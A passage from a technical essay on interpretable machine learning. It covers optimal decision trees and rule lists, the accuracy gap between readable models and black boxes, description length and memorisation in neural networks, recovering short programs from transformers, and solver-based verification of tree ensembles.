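- **Repeated problems:** Asking about collateral and then past defaults leaves the same applicants in a branch as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT identifies a branch by the cases in it, so it solves the problem once.

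GOSDT tracks a lower bound on R and the lowest R it has achieved so far. When the two are equal, it has proved that no tree has a lower R. A user who stops the search early can see the gap between them.

CORELS does the same for decision lists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes how it discards rules that apply to too few cases and beginnings that can't lead to a better list than the best found so far. When several beginnings cover the same cases in different orders, it keeps only the most accurate. It usually finds the best list in seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only lists built from a set of candidate rules collected beforehand.

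Numerical inputs make the search much harder, because every gap between two recorded values, such as two incomes, is a possible threshold. In one data set on reoffending in the Netherlands, nine inputs become 53,890 yes/no questions. Some methods skip any threshold between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed an example in which skipping these thresholds lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

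McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, instead use a black box to guide the search. They train an ensemble of boosted trees and keep only the thresholds it needs. They also cap the tree's depth and stop improving a branch once it matches the ensemble's accuracy there. Together, these three shortcuts typically make the search 10 to 100 times faster. Stopping early on a branch does not make the final tree worse if the best tree misclassifies every example that the ensemble misclassifies.

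*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) saves time by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily further down, where a poor choice does less harm. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) extends GOSDT's approach to trees that predict numbers.

Researchers disagree about how much this extra work improves accuracy. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) finds that optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones if settings such as λ are tuned. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 readable methods on 216 data sets, greedy trees did slightly better than GOSDT's, though classifiers were scored by F1 rather than accuracy. Each final training run had one processor core and five minutes, which may have hurt GOSDT. In both studies the optimal trees were smaller, which is the main benefit for a reader.

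### Recidivism, and seven other data sets

The best-known test case is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The news organisation ProPublica published data from Broward County, Florida, to investigate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that makes such predictions. CORELS found this list:

```
if age 18-20 and male, predict yes
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences, predict yes
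else if more than 3 prior offences, predict yes
else predict no
```

Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists are about as accurate as COMPAS and do as well as random forests. Anyone can see that one of the lists predicts reoffending for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and can object to that however accurate the list is.

McTavish and colleagues fitted trees to records of 6,907 people from the same source. On one of five splits of the data, a tree with 7 leaves was right on 68.9% of new cases and a tree with 9 leaves was right on 69.6%, a difference of roughly ten people. Their single trees sometimes did better on new cases than an ensemble of 100 boosted trees with up to eight leaves each. They also prove that, in general, a single tree of depth 15 can match the flexibility of such an ensemble. A tree that deep could have 32,768 leaves, so almost all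 of the ensemble's flexibility was unnecessary on this data.

Even so, both trees are wrong about three people in ten. Matching a black box is a low standard if the black box also predicts the outcome poorly.

*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the result can change with the data. It compares two readable models, ordinary decision trees and logistic regression, with two tree ensembles, random forests and XGBoost. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes, and data set names are abbreviated as in the paper. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how far the better of the two readable models falls behind XGBoost.

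| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

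The median gap is 0.036, but the size of the gap depends on the choice of data sets. It averages 0.019 on the first three and 0.110 on the last three. The choice of black box matters too, because the decision tree beats the random forest on CA and CO but loses clearly to XGBoost. These trees may be much larger than the ones for recidivism, so the gap for trees with fewer than ten leaves could be wider.

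### Why noise might favour simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of GOSDT and CORELS, has long argued that black boxes are often unnecessary for tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets.

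In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that if very many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. Researchers call these near-equal models the Rashomon set, defined as every model of a given kind whose error on the data is at most θ above that of the best one. If the best error is 20% and θ = 0.01, the set includes every model with an error of up to 21%.

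Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why this set might be large for data about people. Whether someone reoffends or repays a loan depends partly on events that no column records, such as finding a new job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples. If the model is wrong with probability L, the variance per case is L(1 − L), which grows as noise pushes L towards one half.
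2. Higher variance makes accuracy on the training data a worse guide to accuracy on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler kind. When the researchers added noise to four data sets, the same check favoured shallower trees.
4. Among simpler kinds of model, a larger share of all possible models is close to the best. The researchers found this on 19 data sets. With so many good models available, an even simpler one may also do well.

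Random noise in the outcomes also narrows the gap between models. If a share ρ of the outcomes is flipped at random, a model with error L appears to have an error of L + ρ(1 − 2L), so the difference between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a black box has an error of 10% and a small tree has an error of 15%. With one outcome in five flipped, they appear to have errors of 26% and 29%, so the gap falls from five percentage points to three.

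I find the third step more convincing than the fourth. A model belongs to the near-equal set if it does nearly as well as the best model of its own kind, not the best black box. There are only two one-leaf trees, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", so at least half of all one-leaf trees are always in the set, even if both are useless. Only the check on held-out data shows that a simple model can compete with a black box. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is mostly experimental.

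Rudin's argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simpler kind of model can approximate the more complex kind well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines every outcome without noise. The earlier policy of approving anyone who meets at least ten of 19 conditions is an example, although it can be written as a short linear model.

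### Additive models are accurate but longer to work through

Some of the strongest results for readable models come from additive models, which are much harder to work through by hand than a nine-leaf tree. The simplest related model is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. A scoring system can reproduce the loan policy exactly, with 2 points for collateral, 1 for a high income, minus 1 for a past default, and approval at 1 point or more.

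An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(age) + f₃(years in job) + …

A reader can look at the income curve alone and see that the score drops above a certain income. But to follow one case through a model with 30 inputs, the reader has to read 30 values off 30 curves and add them up. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but hardly simulatable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scoring systems as a kind of linear model, and linear models as a kind of additive model, so a good result for additive models doesn't show that the smaller forms would do as well.

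The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees, ranked first among the regression methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and led slightly in classification. That study included no black boxes, but *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did. On health-survey data with 88,413 people in the test set, the EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432 and the best black box 0.8440. As the title indicates, reported accuracy in this field depends less on the kind of model than on leakage, where an input reveals the outcome being predicted.

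Additive models do worse when inputs matter mainly in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if two records agree on whether the applicant has a job. A model that adds up one curve per record can't express this rule, but a tree with four leaves can. Some EBMs add terms for pairs of inputs, which solves the problem but gives readers more to inspect.

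A readable curve can also mislead. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another. If one model's score rises with age and another's falls, a doctor who reads only one of them may mistake its curve for a medical fact. Models that used very few inputs could also miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. When many models are about equally accurate, a readable one is easier to find, but it is weaker evidence about how the world works.

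### What current benchmarks show

Many comparisons that favour small models used random forests or boosted trees as the black box. *TabArena* (2025), which compares models on 51 data sets selected from 1,053, finds that recent neural networks perform as well as boosted trees or better, and that foundation models do too on small data sets. A tabular foundation model is a neural network, trained in advance, that takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of the remaining rows. A small tree that matched the boosted trees of 2021 may therefore still perform worse than the best model available now.

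However, TabArena's ranking can't show how much accuracy a reader would give up. *Position* (2026) explains that the official leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which depend on which model does better in each comparison, so a model that loses narrowly on every data set ranks near the bottom. For yes/no outcomes, the benchmark also measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. A tree with nine leaves gives everyone in the same leaf the same score, so it can rank people poorly even if its yes/no decisions are good.

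*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports average accuracy instead. On 55 data sets, the foundation model TabICL reached 83.33%, and three versions that are easier to inspect reached between 82.79% and 82.88%. These versions show how much weight each past case has in a prediction. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, using 512 numbers per case, so a reader can see the weights but can't check the reasons for them.

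### Can anyone predict the gap?

By the argument above, noise should narrow the gap. A larger sample should widen it, because noise then hurts complex models less. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use for their second step, the main term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did very well on small samples but fell behind other readable methods as the samples grew. Its formulas stayed short, and giving it more time didn't help. The researchers think its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

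The number of informative columns also matters. When one column was strongly correlated with the number to be predicted, all the methods did about equally well. Having many columns relative to the number of rows hurt trees and EBMs, but had little effect on linear models and short formulas.

For yes/no outcomes, these properties were almost no help in predicting which method would do better. A model trained on them rarely improved on a constant guess. The study compared readable methods only with one another, so the gap between a readable method and a black box might be easier to predict, but nobody has shown that it is.

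Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different data. Semenova and colleagues have criminal justice, healthcare and lending in mind, where outcomes are noisy and a few columns may carry most of the information. General benchmarks also include data with cleaner outcomes and more complicated patterns. Both sides can be right about their own data, but a lender can't tell from either result whether a small model would match a black box on its own records.

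The lender can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them on held-out applicants. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and moving gradually to more complex ones, measuring the gain each time. If the black box is one percentage point more accurate, the readable model will make 1,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applications, unless its readers find and fix enough faults to close the gap.

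## Do perception, language and open-ended tasks have a short program at all?

A lender's table has named columns, whereas a photograph is a grid of brightness values and a page of text can be about anything. A program that matches today's neural networks on photographs or text would probably have to be very long, partly because the networks store so many separate facts and rare cases. But nobody can prove that no short program exists, and researchers have found that some small networks carry out programs of only three lines.

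### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. We can apply the idea to a task by writing down the right answer for every possible input in a fixed order. The loan policy becomes 11110010, one bit for each row of its table.

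Real data is noisy, so a model that gets every past case right may mostly be a list of accidents. A two-part code charges for both the model and its mistakes. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain it as a message from Alice, who knows the inputs and their labels, to Bob, who knows only the inputs. Alice sends a model, then whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions:

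total bits = bits for the model + sum of −log₂ p over all cases

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A label with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits.

Suppose half of a lender's 10,000 past applicants repaid their loans, so that sending the outcomes without a model takes 10,000 bits. The lender has two models, and each one's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

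| Model | Bits for the model | Accuracy | Total for 10,000 applicants | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 200 | 90% | 4,890 | 47,100 |
| Longer program | 2,000 | 95% | 4,864 | 30,640 |

With 10,000 applicants the models are about equally good, but with 100,000 the longer one is clearly better. More data can justify a longer model even if the task stays the same.

### Most functions have no short program

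k yes/no inputs have 2ᵏ possible combinations. A function assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible functions. With three inputs, for example, there are 256 possible loan policies.

Most functions that give a yes-or-no answer from k yes-or-no inputs have no program much shorter than a full table of their answers, which takes 2ᵏ bits. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, and each computes at most one function. For k = 20, the table takes 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one function in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter. For most of these functions, even a program that may be wrong on 10% of the input combinations needs about 557,000 bits.

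Blier and Ollivier use the same argument for random labels. If someone gives each of 60,000 images one of ten labels at random, listing the labels takes about 199,000 bits, and there is at least a 99.9% chance that no code can save more than 11 bits. A neural network can learn to reproduce the random labels perfectly, but describing the network then takes about as many bits as listing the labels.

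None of this shows how long a program a real task needs, because real tasks aren't random picks from all possible functions. For example, the policy "approve if at least ten of these 19 conditions hold" covers 524,288 combinations and fits on one line. Recognising a dog in a photograph must also have some structure, or nobody could learn it from examples, but we can't tell by counting functions how much that structure shortens the program.

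No general method can find the shortest program either. Suppose a method could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program could then use this method to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million.

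Solvers can prove that a decision tree is the smallest one for a given set of data, because there are finitely many smaller trees and each can be checked against the data. The same check can't always be done for programs, because some run forever and no method can always tell which ones. Years of failing to find a short program for recognising dogs therefore wouldn't prove that none exists, though finding one would settle the question.

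### Image classifiers can have short descriptions that nobody can read

Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of an image collection to someone who already has the images. They used two well-known collections: MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object).

| Method | MNIST, bits | Accuracy on new images | CIFAR10, bits | Accuracy on new images |
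|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| All weights at full precision | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Network set by a few numbers | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Training repeated by the receiver | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

Writing out the weights takes far more space than listing the labels. The last method, called prequential coding, avoids sending any weights:

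1. Alice and Bob agree on a network design and a training method, including its random choices.
2. Alice sends the first few labels without using a model.
3. Both train the same network on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply.
4. Both retrain on all the labels so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the labels. Early labels take more bits to encode than later ones, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) adds up these extra bits to estimate how much information training has put into the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a similar quantity is an upper bound on the network's description length, given the training method and the images.

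The message for MNIST is only about 500 bytes long, but nobody could read it to learn what makes a 7 look different from a 1. The receiver needs all 60,000 images and the training software to decode it, and gets an ordinary network of weights. The result is good evidence that counting weights overstates how much a network has learned about the labels, but it doesn't show that a person could write the same knowledge as a short program.

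The fourth row of the table comes closer to a short program, but it is just as unreadable. It relies on an earlier experiment in which 290 numbers determined an entire network for MNIST. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, or just over a kilobyte. But each number shifts all the network's weights at once in a random direction, so it has no interpretable meaning by itself.

### When accuracy requires remembering rare cases

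*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a short model may have to give up some accuracy. Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes exactly one of a certain species seen from below, and the other photographs don't help to identify it. A model that memorizes this example will do better on similar photographs later. But one example isn't enough to show whether such photographs are common enough to matter or will never appear again. To be nearly as accurate as possible, the model has to memorize rare examples like this one, including those that turn out to be useless.

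Feldman measures how much a learner has memorised the label of a training case by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct on the case, if trained with it) − P(correct on the case, if trained without it)

He works through an example with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

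Feldman cites some experimental support from tests of privacy-preserving training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy protection. Such training also adds random noise, so the loss of rare cases may not explain the whole difference.

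Remembering labels alone takes little space. In Feldman's example, listing the labels of about 8,500 single examples takes about 28,000 bits if there are ten possible labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks require much more. For example, a lender's applicants might fall into many groups. The members of each group give the same answers to certain questions on a 1,000-question form and answer the others at random. A lender that has seen only one member of a group can't tell which answers define the group, so it has to keep nearly all 1,000 to recognise the next member.

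Brown and colleagues show that, on certain tasks, any nearly optimal learner given n examples of d bits each must store an amount of information proportional to n × d, most of it irrelevant to the task. For some of these tasks, a far smaller model, whose size grows only with the logarithm of d, would do nearly as well. A much shorter program therefore exists in these cases, but the learner doesn't have enough data to identify it.

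The proof may not apply to programs written by language models, because it assumes that the learner starts with only general information about the kind of task. A learner that already had the details could write down the best model without using the examples. A language model may have learned from its training data which questions on a loan form usually matter.

The proofs also assume that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data.

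### How much language models store

Researchers have measured how much information a language model can hold by training it on material it can't work out from general patterns. One method uses invented biographies. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts the facts about each invented person at about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on random strings.

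| Estimate | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025 | Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025 | Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, stored in added weights | at least 2.00 |

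The figures from Allen-Zhu and Li come from a summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which adds that storing each parameter in four bits cuts capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a small set of weights added to a trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its figure may be too low, because the largest data set tested gave the highest reading.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, enough for about 336 million of the invented biographies. This is a limit on what the model can store and doesn't measure how much its task requires. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they run out of room, then rely more on general patterns. Some of the space in a large model therefore holds patterns that a shorter program might express.

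In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to separate facts from skills. A founding year, for example, takes about nine bits to store if there are 500 plausible years, and reasoning cannot replace those bits. Li asked 93 models of known size up to 1,400 factual questions and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

Performance on reasoning benchmarks has improved much faster than model size. One estimate is that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed this trend, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 0.0129 a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li measured a rise of 0.0013, which isn't statistically different from zero. Li's study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its questions exclude facts that a model could work out. Still, it's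 good evidence that better training methods have not greatly reduced the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts.

### Are matrices the problem?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that neural networks are hard to understand because of what they learn, not because they consist of large blocks of numbers. To predict all human writing, a model has to represent almost everything people write about. The essay predicts with high confidence that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) would also be hard to interpret at first. It adds that no other known route to general intelligence looks easier to interpret. Brains, for example, use cells that fire at different times, which are harder to study than a sequence of matrix calculations.

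The storage estimates support part of this argument, since a readable program with as many obscure facts would also need room for them. Rules may not be shorter for perception either. No single pixel shows that a photograph contains a dog, so a program has to weigh many weak pieces of evidence. Decision trees are bad at this, which is why the policy requiring ten of 19 conditions needed an enormous tree. But the essay doesn't prove that a simpler model of language is impossible. It treats the answer as obvious and challenges doubters to make better predictions.

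Constructability, the LessWrong plan to replace neural networks with plain code, depends on the opposite being true. Its proposers consider it a central uncertainty whether plain code could beat AlphaZero, a neural network that plays board games, or GPT-2, an early language model. Their estimate of 100 million lines at least allows for a very large program. At 40 characters a line, the code would take up 32 billion bits, slightly more than the 28.8 billion that Morris and colleagues estimate an 8-billion-parameter model can store. The largest model in Li's calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters and could store 100 times as many bits as the code takes up, even at two bits per parameter.

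The estimate is weak evidence that such a program would work, though it isn't absurd. It is based on the number of concepts a person could learn, but people can recognise a face without being able to state the rule they use. The code would also have to be far less repetitive than ordinary software to make full use of the space.

The proposers tested their idea by building a detector for one kind of flower. They trained small neural networks to recognise parts such as petals and combined them, rather than training one network on whole photographs. When half the images showed the flower, the detector was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of similar size. The detector's parts were still neural networks rather than plain code.

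They also had a language model build a map of how visual features fit together, adding details from one image after another. The map kept growing in proportion to the number of images. The proposers hope regular tidying would fix this, but if each new image adds something, the map is partly a record of examples. These results come from an early prototype, so they don't rule out a better version, but they give little reason to expect one.

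*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a narrower task, predicting what someone will do next. A language model writes short Python programs that might explain the person's actions so far, such as picking up toys and putting them on chairs, and the system gives more weight to the programs that fit those actions. Its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of other methods, and it predicted human players' moves in a simple grid world about as well as people did.

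The researchers designed the behaviours in the main grid-world test as ten simple state machines, so short programs for them existed from the start. In the household simulator, the system received a written description of the scene instead of a camera image, and a program can be short when it doesn't have to recognise the toys and chairs itself.

### A short program with a long table

Much of a model's size might come from data that a person could read in a table. A reader can understand and check a row that lists a university's opening year as 1873 without looking at the other rows. If most of a language model's 16 billion bits were facts like this, a moderately sized program could look them up, and people would need to study only the program closely.

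Li's results make this more plausible for facts, because skills seem to compress while obscure facts don't. But nobody has shown how small the part that handles skills can get, or that a person could read it. That part would have to interpret a question, find the relevant rows and combine them, which currently requires a neural network.

The idea works less well for perception. A table could contain every rare bird photograph that Feldman's learner has to remember, and a person could look at each one. But to use the table, the program has to work out which stored photograph a new one resembles, which is most of the original problem. The more readable versions of TabICL had the same weakness on tabular data.

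### Programs recovered from trained transformers

Researchers can sometimes turn a trained network into a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting numbers or copying text. They translated each network into a program whose operations match the network's own: choosing which earlier positions to look at, averaging the information there, and transforming the result. They then removed everything that made little difference to the output and replaced learned matrices with simple standard operations where they could.

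The direct translation of a one-layer network for finding the most frequent character in a string had 56 lines. The translation of a four-layer network for the same task had 16,201,616 lines, because the translation's length grows exponentially with network size. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Each calculates what share of the string each character makes up, uses the shares as scores, and favours the highest.

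The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Recovering a program worked mainly for networks that could handle the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Could handle longer inputs | Program recovered | Could not | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (strings defined by exact rules) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

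This is strong evidence that some trained networks carry out short programs, even if their direct translations are extremely long. A network that has learned a general procedure can apply it to inputs of any length, whereas one that relies on many special cases may fail on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers asked for programs that matched only at the training lengths, they recovered programs for some networks of the second kind, but still found none for other networks.

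The tasks were chosen from problems that computer scientists already knew how to study with short programs, so the results provide little evidence about whether short programs exist for handling photographs or ordinary text. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, though parts of it might.

A recovered program also counted as a success if it matched all the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This is enough to explain the network's usual method, but not to rule out a behaviour, which could still occur on the other 10%.

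### Short programs can be hard and long tables easy

Some of the recovered programs have lines that are hard to read. The program for sorting numbers contains a matrix and a learned function that no standard operation could replace. To work out what the function does, the researchers had to look at its outputs for 12 sample inputs as well as read the line.

Even a very short program with no learned numbers can behave in ways its readers can't fully work out. One such program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it's even, triples it and adds one if it's odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A child can follow a single case, but mathematicians have never proved that the process always reaches 1, so no one can yet guarantee that this three-line program stops for every starting number.

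A table of 100,000 postcodes and delivery charges is long, but a customer needs only one row, and a simple search can confirm that no charge exceeds £20. Kolmogorov complexity measures only length, not how easy the table is to use or check. Clear names, comments and helpful repetition also add length, so the shortest program for a task may well be one of the hardest to read.

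## Can a solver check a tree ensemble or rule set that is too large to read?

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, or proves that none exist. Solvers can quickly check a single decision tree far too large to read, and they have proved facts about ensembles of several hundred trees. But they fail on some ensembles, and the difficulty depends on the question as well as the size of the model.

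### Why trees suit automatic checking

Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, such as all applicants with an income of at least 30,000 and savings under 20,000. Everyone in the box gets the same output, so a solver can deal with the whole box at once. An ensemble adds up one leaf from each tree. Suppose two trees, A and B, score loan applicants, and the lender approves anyone whose total is above zero:

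| Leaf | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | at least 50,000 | any | +3 |
| A2 | under 50,000 | at least 10,000 | +1 |
| A3 | under 50,000 | under 10,000 | −2 |
| B1 | at least 30,000 | at least 20,000 | +1 |
| B2 | at least 30,000 | under 20,000 | −1 |
| B3 | under 30,000 | any | +2 |

There are nine pairs of leaves, but no applicant can reach two of them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
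| A1 | 4 | 2 | impossible |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A3 | impossible | −3 | 0 |

The highest possible score is 4. Adding the best leaf of each tree would give 5, but no applicant can reach all of those leaves, because they require an income both of at least 50,000 and under 30,000. The table also proves that nobody with an income under 50,000 and savings under 10,000 can get a loan, because the two possible totals with A3 are −3 and 0.

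With more trees, a solver has to check whether a single input can reach every leaf in a group. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves that comparing the leaves two at a time is enough. Each leaf covers a box, which is a range of values for each feature. If every two ranges for a feature overlap, the highest lower limit is below every upper limit, so all the ranges share some values. This doesn't work for every shape, since three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

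An ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, before a solver removes the impossible ones. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents a tool that lists all the possible ones, which is practical only if few enough remain. How many remain depends on the number of inputs. The 100 trees contain 700 questions. If these are all about two inputs, with 350 thresholds on each, they divide the applicants into at most 351² = 123,201 boxes, which a computer can easily list. If they are spread evenly over 20 inputs, with 35 thresholds on each, there can be 36²⁰ boxes, or about 10³¹.

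### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble can ever give a positive score is NP-complete. They show that an ensemble can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list, such as "C or not D or I", can be true at once.

Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three conditions. With 13 clauses, each tree gives −13 if its clause is false and +1 otherwise. The total is therefore 13 if all the clauses are true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. A fast method for finding inputs with a positive total would solve every such puzzle quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

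The trees in this proof have only four leaves each, so the difficulty comes from combining trees and remains even when each tree is small. For a single tree, Chen and colleagues give a method for finding the smallest change that reverses a decision, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

### What solvers manage in practice

The proof concerns the worst case, and the ensembles people train may be easier to check. Most experiments have tested robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can reverse the model's decision.

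Kantchelian and colleagues use integer programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each question and another variable for each leaf. The constraints require exactly one leaf per tree and consistent answers, so that an income under 30,000 is also under 50,000. The solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision.

Researchers used a solver to check an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth four that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. The ensemble misclassified only 0.25% of test images, but negligible changes to the pixels could make it fail. They then trained a new ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth six on images altered to cause mistakes. The solver had not finished checking this one after a day.

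Chen and colleagues' method gives up some precision for speed. It divides the trees into small groups, lists the compatible combinations in each, and adds up each group's highest score. The total may be too high, because the best combinations from two groups may be incompatible, like A1 and B3. The method can therefore raise a false alarm, but it never misses a real problem. Merging more groups makes it more precise but slower.

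The table compares the faster method with integer programming. The last column shows how much of the true safety margin the faster method could guarantee. At 79%, for example, if the smallest change that reverses a decision is 0.0028, the method proves that no change below about 0.0022 can reverse it.

| Data | Trees | Maximum depth | Exact answer, time per case | Faster method, time per case | Margin guaranteed |
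|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Forest cover | 80 | 8 | 355 s | 3.4 s | 79% |
| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Particle physics | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |

An exact check was much faster on the ensemble of 1,000 shallow trees than on the one with 300 deeper trees, so the number of trees alone is a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to check.

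*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, which builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. At each step, it extends whichever combination has the highest potential, which is the combination's score so far plus the highest compatible leaf score from each remaining tree. In the loan example, A1 has a potential of 3 + 1 = 4, A2 has 1 + 2 = 3, and A3 has −2 + 2 = 0. Veritas extends A1 with B1 for a total of 4, then stops because no other combination can score more than 3.

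If time runs out, the highest remaining potential is still a valid upper limit on the score. A less cautious version of the search also finds complete combinations early. Each one describes an applicant who would get the combination's score, so that score is a lower limit on the highest possible score. In tests with 25 to 500 trees and 30 seconds per question, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as Chen's method. On three of the four data sets, the gap between its two limits was at most half the upper limit in over 95% of cases. A gap of half the upper limit can still leave a lender unsure whether an applicant could be approved.

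Devos and colleagues note that robustness questions are relatively easy because a small change to one case can reach only a few leaves. Finding the highest score any input can get is much harder because the input could reach any leaf. Like a reader, a solver may therefore have to do far more work to rule out a behaviour on all inputs than it did in most of these experiments.

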